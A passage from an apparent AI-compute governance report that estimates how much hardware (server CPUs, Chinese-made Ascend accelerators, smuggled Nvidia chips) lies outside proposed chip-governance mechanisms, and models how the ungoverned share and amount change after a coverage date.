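Memory bandwidth lowers the total somewhat. A typical AMX server has eight memory channels per CPU, which at 4,800 million transfers per second provide 307 GB/s. That is 9% of an H100's bandwidth, at least as large a share as the chip's speed. But many owners fill only half the channels, which leaves the CPU with under 5% of an H100's bandwidth and makes memory the tighter limit. Rating each chip by the tighter limit, speed or bandwidth, lowers the AMX total from 2.0 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents and the whole fleet's to about 1.8 million. Memory would also limit the flagship 6980P at its higher clock speed, to about a quarter of an H100.

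A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need roughly 280,000 to 400,000 ordinary two-CPU servers with AMX, and a run of 10^27 FLOP about ten times as many. With only the fastest Xeons, the smaller run would need 69,000 servers, whose CPUs alone would draw 69 megawatts, compared with 26 megawatts for H100s doing the same work. These estimates assume 35% utilization, which is probably generous because the servers would have to exchange gradients over networks designed for web traffic.

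The largest cloud companies might have enough servers for the 10^26 run. Intel's slides give 40% as a typical load, so a lot of the capacity sits idle. But these companies also own millions of H100-equivalents in accelerators, which could do the run with far fewer machines. CPUs are a plausible source of gradients only for someone with many servers and hardly any accelerators, and only under a low limit. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 2,800 to 4,000 ordinary AMX servers, which many companies and universities have.

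### Generating text on CPUs

CPUs are better suited to generation. A server can hold far more memory than an accelerator. One of the test machines in Intel's *Performance Index* has two 6980Ps and 3,072 GB of memory, enough for a model with two trillion weights at one byte each.

Speed then depends on how fast the CPUs can read the weights. The two CPUs together read up to 1,690 GB/s. If the model uses a thirtieth of its weights for each token, as Kimi K2 does, every token requires reading 67 GB, and the server generates at most 25 tokens per second for a single user. It can generate more tokens per second in total by working on many texts at once, because they share some of the reading. Such a server has about half the memory bandwidth of an H100. If generation made up a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP training run, that generation would need 9,200 H100s, and matching their bandwidth would take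 about 18,000 of these servers.

That is a large purchase, especially at 2026's high memory prices, but the servers could be anywhere and would not need fast links to each other. Makers do not recommend CPUs for models of this size. Intel suggests Xeons in its slides for models with fewer than 20 billion weights, and StorageReview describes models of 3 to 8 billion weights as the kind increasingly run on AMD's new CPUs.

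### Why optimizer steps suit CPUs

Engineers have moved optimizer steps to CPUs for years to save accelerator memory. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) identifies which parts of training to move. The forward and backward passes need more arithmetic as the batch size grows, but the optimizer step does not, so a slow processor can keep up with the optimizer as long as batches are large.

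For each weight, the GPU normally holds a 16-bit working copy (2 bytes), a gradient (2 bytes) and the optimizer's data (12 bytes). ZeRO-Offload leaves only the working copy on the GPU, an eighth of the total. At each step, the GPU sends 2 bytes of gradient per weight to the CPU and gets 2 bytes of updated weight back. Ren and colleagues prove that no other way of moving the whole optimizer to the CPU needs less traffic.

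With this method, a single Nvidia V100 GPU with 32 GB of memory trained a model with 13 billion weights, compared with 1.4 billion without it. The CPUs updated 10 billion weights in 2.57 seconds, while the GPU would have needed one second. The method also worked on 128 GPUs, but with 64 or more, training was faster without it because the GPUs had enough combined memory and the transfers to the CPU only added time.

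#### What offloading costs

Offloading can be very slow when a few fast GPUs share one CPU. *ZenFlow* (Lan, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on four A100s. A step took 0.5 seconds on the GPUs alone and 7 seconds when ZeRO-Offload moved the optimizer to a 64-core AMD CPU. Each update took 4.6 seconds on the CPU, and the GPUs were idle for up to 5 seconds of every step.

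ZenFlow recovers most of this loss by handling large and small gradients differently. In one test, the largest 1% of gradients accounted for 89% of the total squared magnitude, and they mostly belonged to the same weights from step to step. ZenFlow therefore updates the most important tenth of the weights on the GPU at every step. It sends the other gradients to the CPU, which adds them up and applies them every fourth step while the GPUs continue training. Training ran 4.3 times as fast as with ZeRO-Offload on average, and up to 5 times as fast, with about the same accuracy on four language tasks.

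This result is limited evidence about frontier training for two reasons. Even if a 7-second step became five times faster, it would take 1.4 seconds, nearly three times as long as without offloading. The CPU baseline also looks slow, because at the rate Ren and colleagues measured on older Xeons, the same update would take 1.8 seconds instead of 4.6.

Lian and colleagues tackled the same idle time on the GH200, where the CPU and GPU exchange data about 14 times as fast as over the expansion slot of an A100 server. Older offloading software left the GPU idle for 40 to 50% of each step. Their system, SuperOffload, starts updating weights before it has checked all the gradients for errors, and undoes the update if a check fails. In a test with a 175-billion-weight model on 16 GH200s, it undid updates in only 0.12% of steps after the first thousand. It also keeps the last few updates on the GPU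 and uses a faster version of the optimizer for the Grace CPU. Together, these changes raised the speed of training a 5-billion-weight model on one GH200 from 116 to 239 TFLOP/s. SuperOffload was up to 67% faster than training on the GPU alone, partly because it freed enough memory that the GPU did not have to recompute intermediate results.

#### Offloading as standard software

Operators do not have to write this software themselves. SuperOffload comes with DeepSpeed, a widely used open-source training library, and users can turn it on with one line in a settings file, according to PyTorch's *SuperOffload*. Nvidia's training software also has a switch for moving the optimizer. Nvidia's *CPU Offloading* reports that training a 30-billion-weight model slows by a factor of 1.9 when a quarter of the optimizer's data is on the CPU and 4.2 when all of it is. The guide recommends against offloading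 when speed is the top priority.

Some offloading uses only the CPU's memory. In June 2026, PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* described a tool that stores intermediate results from the forward pass there and fetches them just before the backward pass needs them. On eight H100s, freeing 10% of peak GPU memory reduced training speed by less than 1%, and freeing 33 to 38% reduced it by about 20%. The GPUs still did all the computation, so a meter on them would have counted every operation.

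Most people who use these tools have too few accelerators for the model they want to train, so finding one of the tools on a cluster proves nothing about the owner's intent.

### How many servers the optimizer would need

For the model with two trillion weights, the gradients add 8 TB to the optimizer's 24 TB if each takes 4 bytes, for a total of 32 TB. To update all the weights in about four seconds, 5% of a 78-second training step, the CPUs must together handle 500 billion weights per second. The table uses the speeds that the three research groups measured, except in the last row, which is calculated by assuming that the two Xeon 6980Ps achieve 74% of their peak memory bandwidth on this work, as the Grace CPU did.

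| Server | Weights updated per second | Servers needed for speed | Servers needed for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AMD EPYC 7742, 1 TB (Lan and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 330 | 32 |
| Two Xeon 8168s, 1.5 TB (Ren and colleagues) | 3.9 billion | 130 | 22 |
| One Grace CPU, 480 GB (Lian and colleagues) | 13 billion | 38 | 67 |
| Two Xeon 6980Ps, 3 TB (calculated) | 45 billion | 12 | 11 |

A dozen of the best current servers could thus do the job, as could a few hundred older ones. In the earlier estimate of 24 servers with 1 TB each, every server needed about 600 GB/s. A single Grace CPU sustained about 370 GB/s on this work, so a server with two would be fast enough. The network is a harder constraint for a small group of servers. Even at 2 bytes per weight, 4 TB of gradients must arrive and 4 TB of weights must leave within the four seconds, so each of the twelve servers would need at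 least two 400 Gbit/s network cards.

### The CPUs that accelerators already have

An operator could avoid the network problem by using the CPUs in the accelerator servers. A GPU server needs a host CPU to prepare the training data, pass them to the GPUs and save copies of the model. Intel's slides show two Xeons in Nvidia's standard eight-GPU server, so the 36,700 H100s of a 10^26 FLOP run would come with about 4,600 servers and 9,200 CPUs.

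The optimizer's work is small when spread over those servers. Each server would update 435 million weights per step and hold about 7 GB of the data. Even at the slowest rate in the table, an update would take 0.3 seconds, or 0.4% of a 78-second step. The published tests showed large slowdowns because they ran a whole model on a few GPUs with very short steps. Those slowdowns would mostly disappear at frontier scale.

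In a very large run, moving the optimizer's data to the host CPUs would free only about 0.7 GB on each 80 GB accelerator, so the developer would have little reason to do it. A verifier who found this could fairly ask why, although the developer might be using the same software for small jobs.

The supply of server CPUs does not limit the offloading of optimizer steps, and a rule could prevent this offloading only by putting a mechanism on every host CPU as well. That would gain a verifier very little, because optimizer steps account for only billionths of a training run's FLOP.

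### The server-CPU market in 2026

The AI boom is now raising demand for CPUs too. AMD (2026) attributes the growth to ordinary servers, host CPUs, and the sandboxes in which AI agents run programs. According to ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*, AMD says that AI data centers have gone from one CPU for every four GPUs to one for every GPU, and that the number of CPUs per GPU is still rising. AMD sells CPUs and so has an interest in this claim, but if it is right, a cluster of 36,700 accelerators would come with 36,700 CPUs instead of 9,200.

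The new chips also move data faster. AMD's Venice generation, which includes the EPYC 9996, has more than twice the memory bandwidth of its predecessor. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* gives an expected release date of the last quarter of 2026 for the 256-core model and 2027 for the full range. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD will follow Venice in the second half of 2027 with Verano, a 72-core CPU designed specifically to host accelerators.

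Arithmetic speed will probably improve less. AMD and Intel have agreed on a common set of matrix instructions called ACE. XPU.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) predicts that ACE will enlarge a CPU by only 3%, while an AMX unit takes up 12% of the chip. Because ACE adds so little hardware, it would speed up AI models only modestly. It would bring matrix instructions to AMD's servers, but XPU.pub also notes that Arm designs, which have more capable matrix instructions, are quickly taking market share from both companies.

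## How many accelerators lie outside the rules through domestic production or smuggling?

At the end of 2025, China held accelerators equivalent to roughly 2 million H100s. Their combined peak speed is about the same as that of all the world's server CPUs, but companies can use them for large training runs. Chinese companies designed about half of this hardware, and smugglers brought in between a quarter and a third. How much of it is ungoverned depends largely on which governments have joined the rules.

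### What Huawei makes

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI accelerators, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025, probably equivalent to about half a million Nvidia H100s in computing power, and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch also estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is 26 times Huawei's total, because Nvidia will sell about four times as many chips and its average chip is more than six times as fast.

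Huawei's new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as the 950 on 8-bit numbers and 6.75 times as fast on 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI expects the on-paper gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's accelerator production in 2026. The models differ mainly in their memory. The best accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor.

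| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.77 | 3.2 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for 80,000 |

These chips are better at generating text than their H100-equivalents suggest, because they have the combined memory bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s but the arithmetic throughput of 880,000. An operator would therefore get more out of them by offloading generation than training steps.

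Training on Ascends has been difficult because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but went back to Nvidia after Huawei engineers sent to help could not complete a run. More recently, the Chinese delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible. If the chips were 910Cs, the cluster was equivalent to about 38,000 H100s, close to the number required for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilization.

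### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Published figures for Huawei's 2026 output differ by a factor of seven, mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate for 2026 | What it counts | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs | 0.12 |
| Institute for Progress | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 0.16 to 0.40 |
| Bloomberg, on Huawei's plans | 600,000 Ascend 910Cs | 0.46 |
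| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million Ascends of three kinds | 0.88 |

The second estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, as cited by the Hudson Institute, another think tank. The conversion to H100s assumes that one B300 equals 2.5 H100s, which is the ratio of their performance on 8-bit numbers. If IFP compared the chips on 4-bit numbers instead, its range would correspond to 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s, and its upper end would be much closer to Epoch AI's total.

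Bloomberg's figure comes from a 2025 plan, made before Huawei had the 950 in production. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relays it along with a target of up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a 910C contains two, so 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 finished 910Cs.

US officials said in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. Stockpiles explain most of the difference. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, according to The Decoder's summary of an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei got them despite export controls, partly through a shell company. An estimate of what Chinese factories could make would leave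 those dies out, so a verifier counting all Ascends has to add them.

Epoch AI's higher figure seems the better guide to the 2026 stock. It matches the 1.5 million units that Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The lower figures are more useful for judging how many units Huawei can keep making once the foreign parts run out, which Epoch AI expects in 2026.

### The limits on Chinese production

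China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend made at SMIC takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

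SMIC could still make far more Ascends than Huawei can equip with memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers per month for 2026 and describes a scenario that uses at most 20,000 of them. Each Ascend 950 die measures about 400 square millimeters, so a wafer holds roughly 140. Epoch AI illustrates SMIC's defect rate with a phone chip design of 137 square millimeters, for which 70% of the chips work. At the same defect density, 35% of the larger dies would work, which gives about 50 good dies per wafer, enough for 25 Ascends. The 20,000 wafers per month would then yield about 6 million Ascends a year, four times the 2026 estimate, before any losses in packaging.

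HBM is the tighter limit. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect around the end of 2024. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is slowly replacing the foreign HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

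That is small compared with Nvidia's output, but it would be enough for more than two training runs of 10^27 FLOP. The ceiling rises quickly after that. Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under what Epoch AI calls optimistic assumptions about memory.

Demand inside China will probably absorb these chips. Huawei admitted in September that it could not make enough to meet demand, even as it moved up the training version of its next chip by three quarters (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

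### What China holds

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts 1.2 million accelerators from nine smaller Chinese companies. The average chip is a sixth as fast as an H100, so together they come to about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, accounts for 470,000 of the chips (70,500 H100-equivalents) and Baidu's Kunlunxin for 200,000 (25,800). Cambricon has sold 170,000 (44,000) and Hygon 160,000 (26,600). Some of these counts stop in mid-2025, so the true number is somewhat higher.

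ChinaTalk adds these to the Ascends, the chips that China bought legally and the chips that smugglers brought in.

| Accelerators available to China | Median (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.1 |
| Foreign, legally bought | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| Foreign, smuggled | 0.45 | 0.19 to 1.3 |
| Total in China | 1.8 | |
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
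| Total | 2.8 | 1.8 to 4.8 |

H20s, the slowed-down Hopper chip, make up nearly half of the legally imported computing power. A second ChinaTalk analyst instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is partly luck because the ranges are wide.

A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million PFLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China.

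The rented chips pose a different problem for a verifier because they are non-Chinese chips located outside China, largely in Southeast Asia. New ones would therefore carry whatever mechanism American rules required. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use them together for one large training run.

### Smuggled chips

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The number probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 chips. About half of the 2025 chips were fast Blackwells, so the total has the computing power of 660,000 H100s (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million).

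#### Two ways to count

Epoch AI makes this estimate in two ways and combines the results. The first starts from public cases of chips diverted from the legal supply chain, which total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It guesses, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators have found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

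The other method uses the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells per year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000, with a longer tail on the high side.

Other estimates are lower. CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. It also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, from which it estimated a stock of about 100,000 H100s. ChinaTalk adds 312,000 for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's market method also follows CNAS. The three estimates are far from independent because they share the same guess about how much a typical vendor sells.

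#### The cases

Two cases make up nine tenths of the publicly alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. Epoch AI estimates that this hardware included about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. But the indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, and the courts have not yet tested the allegations.

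The other case rests on a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's records of its sites covered about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled but allows that none may have gone to China. Most of the remaining cases involve a few thousand chips or fewer.

New cases can shift the totals a great deal. The Supermicro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

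Customs records provide a check that does not depend on which smugglers investigators catch. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s. Some of those servers may be from the known cases, and others may have held no AI chips, but the gap makes the low end of the range look less likely.

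Smuggled chips are probably less useful than the same number of legal ones. Some vendors described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips. If the allegations are right, however, buyers of the Supermicro and Megaspeed chips would have received enough through one shipment route to build a large cluster.

Better enforcement could reduce smuggling. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based location checks, which companies could use to comply with the Chip Security Act. The researchers do not expect any method to stop smuggling altogether.

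### Sales to China, and China's reluctance to buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a license even for the H20, but it lifted that restriction in July. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced it would approve sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the US government had cleared for China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

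Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has reviewed license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, Forkast reports. The H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 (15,824), qualifies for this review. The B200 doesn't, because its score is about two and a half times as high. Sellers must also meet six conditions, including caps on shipments and a review by an independent laboratory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* mentions a further requirement that sellers show the exports won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

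Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's business there has "dropped to zero", which Forkast attributes to the American conditions. Beijing's policy matters at least as much. China restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed sales again. IFP expects the Chinese government to keep up demand for domestic chips through purchasing mandates and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure, whatever the United States does.

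China has also objected to proposed tracking features. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, pointing to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. Such objections make a mechanism designed in the United States a weak tool for governing Chinese compute, because the more the mechanism reveals, the more reason Chinese buyers have to choose Huawei's Ascend chips, which lack it. Scarcity limits this effect for now, since Huawei cannot supply everyone and Chinese developers still take Nvidia chips when they can get them.

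### How the regime's membership changes the count

If only the United States and its allies require a mechanism, every Chinese-made accelerator stays outside the rules, whenever it was made. Those accelerators total about 0.9 million H100-equivalents through 2025 and 1.8 million by the end of 2026, not counting smaller companies' output.

Smuggled chips already in China are legacy accelerators, as ungoverned as the same models in the United States. Chips smuggled after the coverage date would carry a mechanism, and its effectiveness would depend on its design. A chip that stops working without a fresh license would be of little use to a buyer who could neither obtain one nor defeat the check. A meter would keep recording use, but nobody would collect the readings.

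Scher and colleagues propose a joint agreement under which China, like the United States, would declare its accelerators and admit inspectors to its factories. Declared Ascend chips could be kept in monitored buildings even if they had no built-in mechanism, so only hidden chips would remain ungoverned. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert factory could not make frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. If so, hidden chips would have to come from the existing stock or from declared factories that falsify their records.

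Falsifying figures for new production looks difficult at large scale. A 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 730,000 Ascend 950s, half of Huawei's 2026 output. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 73,000, about 5% of a year's output, which a determined state might hide by overstating the number of defective chips.

The existing stock is the harder problem, because outsiders know its size only roughly. ChinaTalk's range for Chinese-made chips is 540,000 H100-equivalents wide, and Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million wide. China could omit from its declaration the 367,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 10^27 run, and the declared total would still fall well within the published estimates. Smuggled chips would be the easiest to omit, because their buyers already have reason to hide them. The verifier would need past factory, memory and customs records to narrow the range.

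Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of a global total of 20.2 million accelerators to an owning company. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these as chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure is close to the sum of legal purchases and Huawei's output, so it probably excludes the smuggled hardware.

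Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for joint US-Chinese regulation, aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5% of the end-2025 stock would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP and nearly enough for one of 10^27. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, rates the collapse of the deal as a bigger risk than a covert project. After a collapse, China's declared accelerators would immediately become ungoverned again, though the verifier would know where they had been.

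### Against the table of needs

The table compares the pools with the needs of a 90-day run at 35% utilization. The IFP row uses the 8-bit conversion.

| Pool | Size (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP | Share needed for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators in China, end of 2025 | 1.8 | 2% | 20% |
| Chinese-made, through 2025 | 0.90 | 4% | 41% |
| Huawei's 2026 output, Epoch AI | 0.88 | 4% | 42% |
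| Huawei's 2026 output, IFP | 0.16 to 0.40 | 9 to 24% | 92 to 240% |
| Smuggled through 2025, median | 0.66 | 6% | 56% |
| Smuggled through 2025, low and high | 0.29 to 1.6 | 2 to 13% | 23 to 130% |
| Huawei's Horinger data center | 0.081 | 45% | 450% |

Under US-only rules, China has enough ungoverned hardware for a 10^26 run on any of these estimates, and no need to hide it. Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, could do such a run in about 41 days. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. A 10^27 run would require a national effort. At 20% utilization, which might be realistic for Ascends with today's software, it would use 73% of Huawei's 2026 output for three months, while Chinese companies are short of chips for other uses.

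### Other countries

No other country outside the American supply chain could make a meaningful number of accelerators. About 18% of the computing power sold since 2022, some 3.6 million H100-equivalents, went to places other than the United States and China. That is enough for nearly ten runs of 10^27 FLOP, but these countries mostly imported the chips. New imports from American companies would carry a mechanism under US rules, so these countries' ungoverned stock would stop growing at the coverage date.

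Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three companies that supply nearly all HBM. Rules on new chips would fail without the cooperation of Taiwan and South Korea. Both governments depend on the United States for their defense, so neither is likely to let its companies supply a rival source of ungoverned chips.

China could export its own accelerators. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026). These sales will probably be small as long as Huawei cannot meet demand at home. But even 73,000 Ascend 950s would give a country that has no chip industry and never signed the rules enough hardware for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

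## How does the ungoverned share of the fleet change over time?

The counts of ungoverned hardware so far mostly describe a single date, the end of 2025. After a coverage date, old accelerators break down or go out of service and most new ones carry a mechanism, so the ungoverned share of the fleet (all the accelerators in service) falls every year. It falls fast if sales keep growing at close to their recent pace. The amount of ungoverned hardware falls much more slowly and can even rise, and an operator's ability to do a hidden training run depends on that amount.

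### A small model

The model has three inputs. The growth factor, G, is the factor by which the fleet's computing power grows each year, after subtracting retired chips. The survival rate, d, is the fraction of legacy computing power still running a year later. Leakage, e, is the fraction of computing power added after the coverage date that escapes governance, for example because it comes from a country outside the rules.

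Suppose the fleet has computing power S on the coverage date, all of it legacy. After t years the fleet has grown to S × G^t, and S × d^t of the legacy hardware is left. The rest, S × (G^t − d^t), is new, and a fraction e of it has leaked. The ungoverned amount is therefore

A = S × [d^t + e × (G^t − d^t)]

and dividing by the size of the fleet gives the ungoverned share:

share = e + (1 − e) × (d/G)^t

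The term (d/G)^t is the legacy hardware's share of the fleet. It shrinks partly because old chips retire, but mostly because the fleet grows. The ungoverned share never falls below e, however long the verifier waits.

A survival rate of 0.9 means owners lose 10% of their legacy computing power each year. Leakage of 5% seems plausible if China stays outside the rules. The chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 came to about 4% of the computing power sold in those years, and Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about 3% of the computing power chipmakers will probably add this year.

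The fleet's growth rate can reasonably be put at either 3.3 or about 2.5 times per year. Epoch AI found the higher rate by fitting a trend to quarterly sales since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. This is the growth rate of sales, but a fleet built from steadily growing sales ends up growing at the same rate. The trend includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. The lower rate is Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2024.

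Spending trends give a lower value of G. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies are raising capital spending by about 70% per year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective per year. Together these give 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2, so 2.25 is a fair cautious case. The table also includes G = 1.5, for a slump. The last column starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

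| G | e | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Amount after 3 years (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0 | 27% | 7% | 2% | 14.6 |
| 3.3 | 5% | 31% | 12% | 7% | 49.8 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 40% | 16% | 6% | 14.6 |
| 2.25 | 5% | 43% | 20% | 11% | 25.2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 60% | 36% | 22% | 14.6 |
| 1.5 | 5% | 62% | 39% | 26% | 17.2 |

### A falling share and a rising amount

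With G at 2.25 and leakage at 5%, the ungoverned share of the fleet falls from 100% to 43% after one year, 20% after two and 11% after three. Over the same period, the fleet grows from 20 million H100-equivalents to 45, 101 and 228 million. The ungoverned amount dips to 19.4 million in the first year, then rises to 20.5 and 25.2 million. In the third year, 14.6 million of it is surviving legacy hardware and 10.7 million has leaked.

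The ungoverned share of the fleet would fall by almost nine tenths, but the amount of ungoverned hardware would grow by a quarter. That hardware would be enough for 69 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^27 FLOP, up from 54 on the coverage date.

Faster growth lowers the ungoverned share but raises the ungoverned amount. With 5% leakage, as G rises from 2.7 to 4.1 (Epoch AI's interval), the share after three years falls from 9% to 6%, while the amount rises from 34 million to 83 million. Without leakage, growth doesn't affect the amount, and the 14.6 million in the table is 73% of 20 million whatever the growth rate.

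Leakage therefore has to be very low for the ungoverned stock to fall. For the stock to be no larger after three years than on the coverage date, leakage must stay below 2.5% if G is 2.25, and below 0.8% if G is 3.3. Legacy chips make up the larger part of the ungoverned stock in the early years, but at 5% leakage and G = 2.25, leaked chips overtake them after about three years and four months.

### Slower growth

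Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and warns that further rapid growth is not guaranteed. But the fleet would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat. Extending the earlier sales projection by one quarter puts the fleet at about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including about 33 million sold that year. If annual spending then stayed constant, chip performance per dollar rose 30% a year, and 10% of the fleet retired each year, G would be about 1.7 in 2027, 1.5 in 2028 and 1.4 in 2029.

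A slump would keep the ungoverned share high, with a quarter of the fleet still ungoverned after three years at G = 1.5. The amount of ungoverned hardware would be lower than in a boom, because fewer new chips would mean fewer leaked ones. Owners who could not afford new hardware would probably keep their old chips longer, which would offset some of that reduction.

The growth rate also depends on how one measures computing power. Li found 4.6-fold yearly growth in the capacity to run AI agents. At that rate, legacy chips would make up only 4% of the total after two years. An operator who offloaded generation to old chips would fall behind the open frontier faster than one would expect from the H100-equivalent count, although the chips would work as well as before.

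### A later coverage date

The formula for the share does not include S, so the ungoverned share one, two or three years after the coverage date does not depend on how late that date is. The ungoverned amount grows by a factor of G with each year of delay. The table starts from the projected 53 million at the end of 2026.

| Coverage date | Legacy stock if G = 1.5 (millions of H100-equivalents) | If G = 2.25 | If G = 3.3 |
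|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| End of 2027 | 80 | 119 | 175 |
| End of 2028 | 119 | 268 | 577 |

Waiting for old chips to wear out makes up for a delay very slowly. If 10% of legacy computing power disappears each year, undoing a one-year delay takes 7.7 years at G = 2.25 and more than eleven years at G = 3.3.

Ansari cites 18 months as the shortest estimate for developing a mechanism, so a program that started now could not begin covering new chips before mid-2028. By then the legacy stock would be about 97 million H100-equivalents at G = 1.5 and 179 million at G = 2.25. A 10^27 FLOP run would need less than half a percent of either stock.

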